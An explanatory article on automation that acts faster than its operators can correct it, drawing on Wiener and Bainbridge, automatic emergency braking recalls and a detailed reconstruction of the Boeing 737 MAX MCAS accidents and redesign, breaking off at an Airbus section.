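# Automation that acts faster than its operators can respond

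## Why speed makes a machine's mistakes hard to correct

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, in which software applies the brakes when it calculates from camera or radar data that a crash is about to happen. This usually helps, but occasionally the software brakes hard on an open road for something that is not there. By the time the driver works out why, the car behind may have hit the braking car. Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States in May 2026 because a fault in their camera software could set off the brakes unexpectedly. Four rear-end crashes had already happened, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began looking into similar complaints about Daimler trucks in 2023 and has since counted 347 reported incidents, 24 of them with a crash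 or fire.

Engineers build some machines to act before the person in charge can notice, understand and stop them, usually because the danger moves too quickly for a person to respond. When such a machine responds in a way that person doesn't want, it can cause harm before anyone can correct it. This has happened with airliners, ships and spacecraft, and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now raise the same concern.

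Operator intent is what the person or crew in charge wants the whole system to achieve in a given situation. A driver's intent is roughly to keep up with the traffic and arrive unhurt. An automatic system's authority is how far it may move a control or change the state of a machine, so software that can stop a car has more authority than software that can only slow it a little. An override lets the operator stop, reverse or block an automatic action.

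### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) is the classic account of the problem. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He argued against a belief he considered widespread and false, that because people make machines, they can step in at any time and change what a machine is doing.

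Wiener's reply requires only that the machine be faster than its makers, not cleverer, and over a limited range of tasks machines already were. A person may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but understanding takes time. The machine may have finished the job long before its operators understand it well enough to criticize it, and by then their criticism is of no use. Wiener compared this to driving. By the time a driver can react to what they sense and stop the car, "it may already have run head on into a wall."

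He attributed the problem to a mismatch between two time scales, and added that it arises whichever side is faster. The machine therefore doesn't have to be fast in the ordinary sense. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The bottles piled up faster than the owner learned of the problem.

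Turning a machine off helps only if someone knows that the danger point has come. For this reason, in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener doubted the claim, which he had often heard, that learning machines bring no new danger "because we can turn them off when we feel like it." Having built the machine does not give people that knowledge, and the machine's speed makes it harder for them to see the signs and think them through. In the 1960 article he made the same point by describing patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they have no sense of where their limbs are. An operator who has a working override but no information about when to use it is in much the same position.

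Wiener therefore concluded that when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before it finishes, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Speed and irrevocability both matter, because people could stop a slow action partway through or undo a reversible one with little harm done.

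In *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, Wiener explained why a machine's purpose matters so much more when nobody can inspect the machine until the end. People usually get what they want by feedback. They compare their progress with what they expected and turn back if the two don't match, so they can correct a vague or mistaken aim along the way. When the machine runs its own feedback loop out of their view, they lose this chance, and the designer has to foresee every step beforehand. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle by which he could take over.

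Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to play checkers, answered Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and, as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints his claim that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance." Samuel may well have been right about where a machine's intentions come from, but this does not answer the argument about time. If the programmer specified everything in advance, that includes the programmer's mistakes, and someone still has to catch them while the machine is running.

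### The time budget

Wiener gave no formula, but his argument comes down to simple arithmetic. The response window is the time between the start of an automatic action and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. The intervention time is what the operator needs to notice, diagnose and act, plus the time the correction needs to take effect. Correction works only if

noticing + diagnosing + acting + taking effect < response window.

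In a hypothetical case, two cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 20 metres apart. The front car brakes for a phantom obstacle, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later and then slows exactly as the front car did. Each metre per second that the front car loses therefore eventually shrinks the gap by 1.5 metres, so each full second of its braking shrinks the gap by 8 × 1.5 = 12 metres. The response window ends after 20 ÷ 12, or about 1.7 seconds of braking, while the cars are still apart. By then the front car has lost so much speed that they will collide even if it stops braking at once.

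Now suppose the front driver can release the brakes by pressing the accelerator. If the driver takes 0.5 seconds to notice the braking, 1.0 to look ahead and decide that the road is clear, and 0.4 to move the foot, and the brakes take 0.3 to release, the total is 2.2 seconds. That is half a second too long, so the cars collide even though the driver made no mistake.

A quicker driver would help, but this one would have to cut the diagnosis time by more than half. Other changes help more. Widening the gap to 30 metres extends the window to 2.5 seconds, which is enough for the same driver. If engineers instead halve the system's authority, so that the car loses only 4 metres per second each second, the window at the original 20-metre gap is 3.3 seconds. However, the car will then also brake less hard when the obstacle is real.

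The one second allowed for diagnosis is, if anything, too short. In some of the tests under the US rule for these systems, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the driver presses the brake pedal 1.0 second after the collision warning begins. The test procedure sets that figure, which is not a measurement of ordinary drivers, but it covers the whole response of someone who already knows what the warning means and which pedal to press. A driver whose car brakes for no visible reason has to work out what the braking means and which pedal to press.

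### Four ways to depart from what the operator wants

The diagnosis also depends on what has gone wrong, and there are four main possibilities.

The data may be wrong. If a radar fault places an object 15 metres ahead on an empty road, software that is otherwise working correctly will apply the brakes. Even a careful driver who checks the display can miss the error, because a display that uses the same radar will show the same object.

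The data may also be right while the system's model of the situation is wrong. For example, a system may correctly detect a metal plate covering a trench in the road but mistake it for a stopped car. The US standard tests for this by having the car drive towards a steel plate measuring 2.4 by 3.7 metres. The automatic system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) beyond what the driver's braking would produce. NHTSA describes the suspected defect in the Daimler trucks in similar terms, saying the system can "inaccurately identify an object" and command a stop.

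In other cases, the system correctly detects the situation but pursues a goal that suits one part of an operation and harms the whole. Wiener's bottle factory is one example. Another is his machine trained on war games, which might win "a nominal victory on points" but leave the country destroyed, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Similarly, a device might shut down an engine to protect it from damage when the people on board would willingly sacrifice the engine. Because no component has failed in these cases, an operator looking for a fault will not find one.

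A correct action can come at the wrong time. Braking for a stopped car is right at 60 metres but may be wrong a second or two later, when the driver has begun to steer around the car, because a tyre that is braking hard has less grip left for turning.

The distinction affects the remedy as well as the diagnosis. A second sensor may expose a false radar reading, but even perfect sensors would not have saved the bottle factory's owner from bankruptcy.

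Engineers also distinguish between two kinds of unneeded automatic response. A false activation is a response to a danger that does not exist, such as braking for a phantom obstacle. A nuisance activation is a response to a real condition that the operator was already handling, such as braking for a stopped car that the driver is steering around. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), instead classifies cockpit alerts by cause. It defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances even though the system is working as designed. If a car with a working radar brakes for a harmless steel plate, that is a false activation, but the FAA's scheme would class the matching alert as a nuisance.

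False and nuisance alerts also do harm after the event. The FAA warns that when they are frequent, they add to a crew's workload and lower its confidence in the system, to the point where the crew may ignore a real alert. A crew that has learned to doubt its warnings will also take longer to diagnose the next one, leaving less time to respond.

### What automation leaves to people

The discussion so far has assumed an alert, practised and informed operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to expect the opposite. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants them out of the system. Such a designer automates every task they can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to people. People end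 up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, in particular watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become inexperienced again. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

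Automation can also leave operators knowing less about the process when they have to step in. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system at once has had no time to do this and must decide on very little information, so diagnosis takes up more of the time budget.

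Bainbridge pointed to experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by correcting for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

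Her paper is a short review that makes an argument but does not measure how often operators fail in practice. Some of the studies she cited had mixed results. Ephrath and Young, for instance, found that people did better with manual control when managing a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, so automation can free attention as well as dull it. Her argument about practice seems the hardest to refute. The more reliable the automation, the less often anyone has to step in, and she concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

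### Why waiting for a person is often no answer

If people cannot correct a fast machine in time, one could make the machine wait for their permission. For many dangers this amounts to doing nothing. A car at 25 metres per second covers 25 metres during a one-second response, and the stated purpose of the US braking standard is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers do not brake or do not brake hard enough. The standard accordingly gives drivers little say. With exceptions for police vehicles, towing and a few other situations, a carmaker may not provide a control that takes the system below the required performance, and the system must generally return to its default setting each time the driver starts the car. (The published text applies to most new vehicles from September 2029, but NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by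 Two Years* announces a move to put that off.)

Bainbridge thought the choice between an automatic and a manual response should depend on how much time is available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Manual shutdown is workable where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response necessary "whatever the investment needed." In between, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are second nature, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If the emergency calls for more separate actions than a person can perform in time, the machine should do some of them. If no reliable automatic response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, she thought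 the process should not be built.

When a fast machine makes a decision, it relies on judgements its designers made earlier, perhaps by years, with plenty of time but no view of the actual situation. This is why Wiener stressed the machine's purpose, and why it is so hard to be "quite sure" of it. He had little confidence that fail-safe design, which arranges for a device to break down harmlessly, would be enough by itself. It works against a danger the designers already understand, as with a pump that empties itself instead of exploding, but is of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. It also requires a harmless state for the machine to fail into, which not every machine has. Bainbridge gives the example of an aircraft in flight, which has to be kept stable because nobody can simply shut it down.

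## Boeing 737 MAX: a stabiliser command that kept returning

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, and all 346 people on board died. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and software responded by moving the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down. The pilots corrected this, and a few seconds later the software did it again.

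Each of these stabiliser movements could last nine or ten seconds, which is slow compared with an emergency brake. A pilot could stop one partway through with a thumb switch, but the commands returned within seconds, and finding the cause took minutes.

### The tail, the sensor and the new engines

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail that keeps an airliner's nose from pitching up or down. On a 737, pilots push or pull the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. An electric motor can also pivot the whole stabiliser. Pilots use the elevators for immediate changes, then pivot the stabiliser until they no longer have to hold force on the column, which is called trimming.

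The fullest account of the machinery is *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The stabiliser turns through about 17 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in one-degree units, with zero at the extreme nose-down end. Pilots run the stabiliser's motor with thumb switches on their control wheels. If the motor malfunctions, they can cut its power with two cutout switches between the seats and turn the stabiliser by hand with a large wheel in the cockpit.

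The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If it grows too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a small vane on each side of the forward fuselage. When a reading nears the stall angle, a motor called the stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn the pilots.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing found during early design that the engines and their casings pushed the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. The control column would then have felt lighter as the aircraft neared a stall, which certification rules do not allow. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics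 Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack. KNKT adds that Boeing also had a commercial reason, since it wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots moving to it would need no simulator training.

### What MCAS did

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing.) The measured angle of attack also had to exceed a threshold, which varied with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.

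That measurement came from one vane. The aircraft has two flight control computers, each of which reads the angle of attack from the vane on its own side, and only one of them runs MCAS on a given flight. The left computer runs it on the first flight after power-up, and the two alternate after that. Neither computer checked its reading against the other vane before moving the stabiliser.

Once the conditions held, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, or about 0.65 degrees at high speed. If the angle of attack fell far enough, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its starting position. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement by pressing a thumb switch, which also reset the system. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS commanded nose-down again.

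This reset makes sense if the reading is correct and pilots always trim the aircraft back to balance, because each command then starts from a sound position. With a vane stuck at a high value, the five-second timer ran out repeatedly.

Boeing also removed an older protection. On every earlier 737, pulling the column back stopped any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could use the older override without diagnosing the problem, because any pilot pulls back when the nose drops.

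### How partly corrected commands add up

US certification rules require an aircraft to stay controllable after its trim system has run for three seconds. According to KNKT, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in that time, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, a full 2.5-degree command takes about 9.3 seconds, close to the nine and ten seconds the flight recorders later showed.

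The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. A complete command lasted about 2.2 seconds and moved the stabiliser less than the standard three-second failure would, so it hardly mattered how quickly a pilot responded. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees. A complete command could now move the stabiliser about three times as far as the three-second failure, and only a pilot who trimmed promptly could limit the movement to 0.81 degrees.

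Repetition made this worse. Suppose the aircraft starts in balance with the indicator at 5 units, every command runs to its full 2.5, and the pilots then restore *r* units each time. The lowest position, reached at the end of the *n*th command, is

5 − 2.5*n* + *r*(*n* − 1).

If the pilots restore all 2.5 units each time, the indicator never falls below 2.5. If they restore only 2.0 units, or 80 per cent, the successive low points are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Lion Air 610 began its final rapid descent with the indicator at about 1.5. If each correction takes eight seconds, the third low point comes about 54 seconds after the first command begins.

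Two uncorrected commands were enough to bring the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit. When KNKT's investigators tried this in Boeing's engineering simulator, one participant called the control column "too heavy" after two full commands.

They identified three ways the crew could recover. The crew could trim long enough each time to restore the balance completely, or use the cutout switches. The crew could also leave the thumb switches alone and hold the column against that one movement, because MCAS would not act again without a reset. Few pilots would think of this last option, since the natural response to a heavy column is to trim.

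### The flight before the accident

The aircraft used for Lion Air flight 610 had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening as flight 043. Earlier that day, an engineer in Denpasar had replaced its left angle-of-attack vane with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high.

The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and kept going for the whole flight, about an hour and a half. Airspeed and altitude warnings also appeared, because the aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct both readings. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments and concluded that his own was wrong. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The first officer trimmed it back, but MCAS kept moving it.

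A third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain had seen the stabiliser move several times without anyone commanding it. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots memorise a procedure, and threw the cutout switches. When he later restored power, the nose-down movements returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

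KNKT calculated that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to use the cutout, during which MCAS activated 12 times. This was the best case among the three flights, because the crew had correctly judged one set of instruments reliable and had an extra person watching in the cockpit.

### Lion Air 610

The next morning a new crew took off with the same faulty vane. The stick shaker and the warnings began at once. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for ten seconds. The captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds but did not use the trim switch until the stabiliser had stopped moving. When MCAS ran a second time, he trimmed after eight seconds.

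The crew then extended the flaps again for about two minutes, which happened to disable MCAS. Nothing indicates that they knew this, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals. After they retracted the flaps, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 corrections by the pilots before the crash.

For most of this time the captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet by trimming back to more than 5 units after each MCAS command. Meanwhile the first officer was working on a different problem, the unreliable airspeed, and took almost four minutes from the captain's first request to find the checklist for it. One step was to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was in trim and stable, but MCAS kept putting it out of trim.

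About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to fly for a while but did not mention how much he had been trimming. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, moving the trim indicator from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer trimmed back to only 3.6. After further MCAS commands and short corrections, the indicator approached zero. The aircraft kept descending even as the pull on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 for brief two-handed use.

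### Ethiopian 302 and the limits of the cutout

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after lift-off the left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain reversed part of the movement. Five seconds later MCAS moved it again. He reversed all of the second movement, but part of the first remained. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data are consistent with their having used them.

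They cut power to the stabiliser trim after two MCAS commands, compared with twelve for the crew of Lion Air 043. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim on the thumb switches while the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. They tried the hand wheel and reported that it was not working, according to the preliminary findings that KNKT reproduces.

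Air pressure probably made the wheel hard to turn. With the stabiliser nose-down and the pilots holding the elevators up to oppose it, the air put a heavy load on the stabiliser, which anyone turning the wheel had to overcome. That load rises roughly with the square of airspeed. The engines had stayed near take-off power, so the aircraft was gaining speed and the wheel was getting harder to turn.

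About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two very short nose-up movements from the thumb switches. NTSB investigators took this as a sign that the motor had power again. Restoring power was the only quick way to get electric trim back, but it also reconnected MCAS. The last nose-down command began five seconds after those inputs.

KNKT and the NTSB give these figures for the three flights:

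| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane reading above right | about 21° | about 21° | about 59° |
| First automatic movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Automatic nose-down commands | 12 before the crew chose the cutout | at least 26 after the last flap retraction | 4, of which 3 moved the stabiliser |
| Use of the cutout | after 3 min 40 s | none | after the second movement |
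| Outcome | landed in Jakarta | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The cutout therefore worked fully as an override only if the crew first restored the balance. The FAA's directive included a note that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces on the control column before using the cutout, but presented this only as an option. Crews would be reading or remembering the note with a stick shaker going.

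### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and rates how severe each would be. The ratings, in order of severity, are minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, and the more severe the rating, the rarer the failure must be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

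The rating depended on pilots. The NTSB set out four assumptions that Boeing used, all of them consistent with FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, with no special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column, for instance by trimming.
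- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but it did not simulate the faulty vane. The test pilots therefore dealt with a turning trim wheel and a sinking nose, but not with a stick shaker or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

Boeing also did not test repeated commands. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and decided that they were no worse than a single command, reasoning that a pilot would trim out each one. KNKT contradicts itself on whether anyone tested the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. It reports in its factual chapters that Boeing evaluated the low-speed maximum there and rated it minor, but states in its analysis that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees.

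Flight recorder data can be used to check these assumptions. The crews' responses fit the first assumption well, since the captains of both Lion Air flights pulled on the column within about three seconds of the first command. The third assumption failed because pilots did not consistently trim the force away, and when they did, they often trimmed too late or too little. Three seconds is a reasonable estimate of the time pilots took to notice the command and act, but it leaves out diagnosis, which took most of the time available.

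The pilots had good reasons for being slow to diagnose the problem. A classic runaway stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when a pilot used the thumb switch, and then did nothing for five seconds. A related function, the Speed Trim System, turns the same wheel in ordinary flight, so a moving wheel did not by itself indicate a fault. KNKT thought the noise of the stick shaker might also have covered the sound of the wheel.

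Pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing proposed to the FAA that the flight manual and the list of differences from the older 737 leave out the system, because it worked in the background and required no new procedure. The FAA agreed. Their discussions did not cover the kind of failure that later happened.

The "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have pointed the pilots directly to the vane. Boeing intended every MAX to display it when the two vanes' readings differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, concluded that safety did not depend on the alert, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

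### One sensor and a rating of major

The "major" rating also explains why Boeing could rely on a single vane. The rules accept a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour for a major failure, but only one in 10 million for a hazardous one, and meeting that stricter limit usually means comparing two sensors. A hazardous rating would also have required Boeing to trace systematically which faults, alone or in combination, could trigger MCAS.

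KNKT argued that the vanes were not reliable enough for the stricter standard. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. With two vanes on each aircraft, one failure in that period comes to one per million vane-hours. That rate is uncertain because it rests on a single failure. Across all 737s, Boeing recorded 25 stick-shaker activations during or soon after take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly one per 10 million hours. Most of these came from faulty vanes.

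The stronger objection, which applies whatever the failure rate, is that the safety analysis treated the equipment and the pilots as separate defences when one fault could weaken both. Boeing accepted the single vane because it expected pilots to cope if it failed, but the failed vane also produced false warnings that made coping difficult.

The NTSB made a similar criticism in September 2019. It found that the pilots on all three flights had responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing had not considered how several alerts at once would affect them. It noted that a joint FAA and industry study in 2002 had warned that nobody had a satisfactory method for estimating human error in operating a given design.

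It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and other airliner makers should reassess any failure for which they had assumed the crew would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert the crew might face. The FAA should also tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The other two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and to require their installation.

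### The dispute over crews and maintenance

Investigators agree that MCAS pushed the nose down on both flights, but disagree about how much the pilots and maintenance workers contributed to the crashes.

In the Lion Air case, KNKT found fault with nearly everyone involved. The first officer's training records already documented trouble handling the aircraft and identifying checklists. The two pilots worked on separate tasks and shared little of what they knew. Neither declared an emergency, so the controller kept giving them new headings, eight in all.

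The maintenance failures began a year earlier, when Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, rebuilt the replacement vane using a test instrument with a switch for relative readings. With the switch in the wrong position, the instrument would introduce the same fixed error into both of the sensor's outputs without showing it. Investigators reproduced this fault but could not prove that it had happened.

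A check after installation should have caught the error. When investigators fitted a vane with a deliberate 33-degree error to another MAX, the standard test detected it. The engineer in Denpasar said his test had been satisfactory, but he had not written down the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

The captain of flight 043 then reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout. The Jakarta engineers worked from his report, and the fault-finding instructions for those two warnings could not have revealed a misaligned vane. The instructions for the AOA DISAGREE alert would have required a check of the vane's readings, but Boeing's software did not display that alert, so the maintenance failure was partly due to the software.

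KNKT did not rank these causes. Its list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, is in chronological order, according to an accompanying note. The list begins with design assumptions about crew response that followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

Investigators disagreed more bitterly over Ethiopian 302. The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023) reports that Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to uncommanded MCAS inputs caused by faulty sensor data. American investigators objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. They agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but thought a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered.

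NTSB (2022) said it was taking the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report. A month later, NTSB (2023) announced further objections to several findings. The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also complained that Ethiopia had not let it review the final text, although international rules entitled it to. France's investigators criticised the report as well, according to AirInsight. The investigators also disagreed about the vane, which Ethiopia linked to electrical faults and the Americans to a probable bird strike.

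The Americans had a point about the crew. Reducing power would have slowed the aircraft and made the hand wheel easier to turn, and trimming fully before using the cutout would have removed most of the difficulty. But even if this crew could have recovered, that would not show that a manufacturer may count on every crew to do so. Three crews met the failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. That is a small sample, but they were ordinary airline pilots facing the real failure with all its alerts, which Boeing's simulator tests had never reproduced.

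### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had made three main changes to the software.

The computers now compare the readings from both vanes and shut MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing can accept this because the aircraft seldom needs MCAS, which works only at unusually high angles of attack in manual flight with the flaps up. The comparison can show that one vane is wrong but not which one, and it cannot detect the error if both are wrong by a similar amount.

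MCAS now acts only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, so a reading that stays high can no longer produce a series of commands. Boeing also limited the total stabiliser movement so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. That instinctive response is again enough to keep control, which restores some of what pilots lost when Boeing disabled the column's ability to interrupt nose-down trim.

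Boeing made the AOA DISAGREE alert standard, revised the checklists, and added MCAS to the manuals and to training. Pilots now have to complete a session in a full simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had hoped to avoid.

An independent panel reviewed the changes for the regulator and concluded in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) that the new design was safe and complied with the rules, provided that Boeing and the FAA completed eleven tasks, all of which were closed by then. One task concerned possible processor and memory failures in the flight control computers. Simulator tests had revealed the problem, and Boeing added new monitors in response. Another task concerned training on the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. Boeing later satisfied the panel that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength within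 the aircraft's certified limits.

The panel made some longer-term recommendations that were not conditions for returning the MAX to service. It wanted Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority, to help pilots decide what to do first when their workload is high. It also recommended extra training on the trim system for pilots of every 737 model.

### What changed in the certification rules

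In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments for significant changes to an existing airliner design. These assessments must consider how a failure affects the whole aircraft and "realistic pilot response times." Manufacturers must update an assessment when the design changes again and give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind it. KNKT had found that Boeing did not update all its safety documents after raising MCAS's authority from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

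The Act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to explain MCAS to the FAA, even if it considered MCAS a minor background function.

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern cockpit alerting system, which the 737 lacks. When two further versions of the MAX missed that deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing give the whole MAX family an additional, calculated source of angle of attack to compare with the vanes, and a way for pilots to silence a false stall or overspeed warning.

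In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments for airliners. It mainly concerns equipment, including faults that stay hidden until a second one occurs, but it also requires that crews be told about unsafe conditions in time to act. It sets no measured figure for how long ordinary pilots need to diagnose a failure when several alerts arrive together. A manufacturer must still justify its own estimate, and the quality of that estimate depends on whether its tests reproduce everything the crew would see, hear and feel.

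## Airbus A330 and A320: sudden nose-down commands from flight computers

Boeing's MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack vane until Boeing changed it to compare two. The Airbus A330 had compared angle-of-attack data from three sources since the 1990s. On 7 October 2008, false data from one of the three caused an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 to pitch sharply nose-down at 37,000 feet. The command lasted less than two seconds, and the sudden movement injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board.

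In October 2025, a JetBlue A320, a smaller Airbus, was flying from Cancún to Newark when it also lowered its nose without a command from anyone. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. Nobody died on either flight.

### Fly-by-wire control and envelope protection

On a conventional airliner, mechanical linkages carry the pilot's movements to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire aircraft instead have computers that read the position of the pilot's sidestick (a small lever beside the seat), work out how far each surface should move, and send electrical signals to the actuators.

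*In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on Qantas 72 by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the A330's flight control system. The aircraft has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the commands for every control surface, and the others carry them out. If the master fails, another primary computer takes over.

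Because every command passes through the computers, they can limit what the pilot asks for or move a control surface without pilot input. Airbus uses this for envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, pitch, roll, load and angle of attack. If the angle of attack comes too close to a stall, the computers push the nose down. The pilot cannot cancel this by pulling back, because pulling back too far is a common way to stall an aircraft and the protection has to work when that happens.

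This kind of protection depends on accurate data, so when enough equipment fails, the A330 drops from "normal law", with full protection, to "alternate law", with less, and finally to "direct law", in which the control surfaces directly follow the pilot's inputs.

Two mechanisms can lower the nose at a high angle of attack. One guards against a stall and, in the conditions of the Qantas flight, could move the elevators by about 4 degrees. The other counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and can add up to 6 degrees. Together they could command 10 of the elevators' 15 degrees of nose-down travel.

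### Two minutes of false readings

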